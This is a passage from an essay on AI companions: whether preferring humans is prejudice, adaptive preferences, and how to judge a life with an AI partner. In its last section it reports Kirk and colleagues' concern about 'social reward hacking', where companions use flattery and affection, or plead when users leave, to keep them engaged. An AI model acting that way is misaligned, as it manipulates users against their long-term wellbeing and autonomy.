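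This is a good argument for making AI companions available to people whom others neglect, but a poor one for thinking that nothing would be lost if the preference for humans faded. The father gains from the robot whether or not anyone's preferences change, and he is best off if his son still wants to visit. If sons no longer cared for human company, he would still have the robot, but nobody would come to watch the football with him.

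### Whether favouring humans is a prejudice

At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Scott Alexander discusses the charge in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). If an AI were as kind, funny and thoughtful as a person, rejecting it for what it is made of might resemble rejecting someone for their race.

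The charge is fairly weak when applied to friendship alone. People may choose their friends for almost any reason, and someone who wants to grow old with a person who is also growing old isn't treating anyone unjustly. The charge is stronger against laws and customs that put human interests first, and stronger still if some AIs have experiences of their own. If an AI could be lonely, for example, a rule that kept everyone from befriending it would be cruel. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett gives even AIs that don't share human goals a moral value comparable to that of humans, because AIs could well be conscious on various views that treat the mind as physical.

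But evidence that AIs have experiences would also weaken the case that people lose something by preferring AIs to other people. An AI that could suffer would have interests of its own, so a user could care for it for its own sake, and it might be able to care in return. The prejudice would be most serious in the same situation where a human and an AI could be real friends.

Nobody knows yet whether that is our situation. If people wrongly assume that AIs feel nothing, they may treat a vast number of minds badly until someone corrects the error. But if people let AIs replace human beings because they wrongly assume that AIs feel, there may be nobody left to correct it. Alexander worries that only a small share of the useful kinds of information processing might come with consciousness, in which case the most successful AIs could be unconscious.

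That is a good reason to be slow about replacing human relationships, and to keep them going while researchers learn more. It doesn't justify treating AIs carelessly in the meantime, and it has little bearing on whether a particular person should have an AI partner.

Alexander would accept successors more readily if they didn't take over by force. But people could also give up human company gradually, without being forced, because they enjoy the alternative. In his optimistic story, conscious AIs settle the galaxy, and humans may die out because they found robots more fun than real relationships. Whether that is a happy ending depends partly on how much we should trust the choices of people whose tastes the robots had changed.

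### Ten years with an AI partner

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined how people's wants adjust to what they can get. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called wants of this kind adaptive preferences. The fox didn't choose to stop wanting the grapes and learned nothing about how they taste. Elster argued that, because of such cases, we can't judge how well a society serves people just by asking whether they have what they want.

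Suppose the nurse who once typed to ChatGPT at midnight has had an AI partner for ten years. The nurse is content and sincerely wants no other partner. This might be an adaptive preference, if friends had stopped calling and the nurse had adjusted to their absence. Or the nurse might have learned something about what suits them.

Elster proposed a way to tell the difference. A change in what is available may leave someone indifferent between two things, but it shouldn't reverse their preference. If the nurse met a kind and available human partner and soon preferred that person, the earlier contentment was probably sour grapes. But nobody can supply such a partner for a test, and a nurse who has stopped going out is unlikely to meet one.

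The same suspicion applies to people who prefer humans now, since most of them grew up with no alternative.

There are at least three ways to judge whether a change like the nurse's was for the better. One can ask whether the person is satisfied afterwards, whether they would have agreed to the change beforehand, or whether they would endorse it after reflecting with good information about both ways of life. The table compares the nurse with two people whose cases are easier to judge.

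| Person | Would have agreed beforehand | Satisfied afterwards | Would endorse it after informed reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child made to take piano lessons who grows to love playing | No | Yes | Probably |
| A prisoner who, after thirty years, is afraid to leave his cell and wants to stay | No | Yes | Probably not |
| The nurse, after ten years with an AI partner | Probably not | Yes | Unclear |

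The first two tests can't distinguish the pianist from the prisoner. Judging a change by whether people are satisfied afterwards would also mean approving any technology that changed people enough to make them like it. Requiring their agreement beforehand lets people veto a new life they haven't tried, and would rule out many changes that people are later right to be glad of.

Informed reflection seems the best of the three because it gives a sensible answer in both cases. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, include it among their conditions for acceptable AI influence, along with accurate beliefs and limits on manipulation. They also point out that preferences change throughout life. For instance, people tend to care more about close relationships as they get older. So a change in what someone wants is not by itself a sign of damage.

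But ten years of the relationship have influenced the nurse's thinking, and the nurse may well talk the question over with the AI. A few months away from the AI, among other people, would help, as would a note written at the start about what would count as the relationship going wrong. If the nurse still preferred the AI after that, other people would have little reason to call the preference a mistake, although Nozick and Helton could still say that the nurse was missing something.

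The test is harder to apply when a whole society changes. The nurse can ask friends who married what it was like. If everyone had an AI partner, nobody would have recent experience of a human one, and informed reflection would hardly be possible. This is a reason to want some people to keep choosing human partners, whichever kind turns out to be better.

### What a good companion would do

AI researchers usually try to make a system do what people want, as if those wants were fixed. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out that a companion changes the wants it is supposed to serve. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean judging an AI by how it behaves within the social and psychological world it creates with its user, where each influences the other over time.

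They call the main danger "social reward hacking". An AI that is rewarded for long conversations or high ratings may use flattery and affection to get them, in ways that harm the user's long-term wellbeing. It can learn to flatter without intending to, because users rate flattery highly, and the user then comes to want more of it.

Kirk and colleagues base their alternative on three psychological needs: to be capable, to make one's own choices and to feel connected to others. A companion designed around these needs might help the nurse plan a difficult talk with a ward manager instead of only sympathising every night. It wouldn't plead when the nurse logged off or deleted the account. It might also point out that the nurse hadn't mentioned a friend in weeks. Kirk and colleagues want systems that help users notice patterns they wouldn't endorse if they were aware of them, which is close to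 the test of informed reflection.

The proposal is clearest about manipulation, and it would rule out much of what companion apps do now. It is less helpful for judging an honest companion that its user simply likes better than people. Kirk and colleagues ask, but do not answer, how to weigh a user's present wishes against their future good, how people can stay in charge of their own choices when an AI keeps influencing what they want, and how to balance good AI companionship against the need for human connection.

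A companion can't be neutral on these questions. If it keeps encouraging the nurse to call friends, it is influencing what the nurse wants, and the nurse may find this as irritating as a parent's advice. If it never mentions friends, the nurse may gradually stop thinking of them. Its designers have to choose between these approaches or have the companion ask the nurse at the start and again every year or so, since the answer may change.
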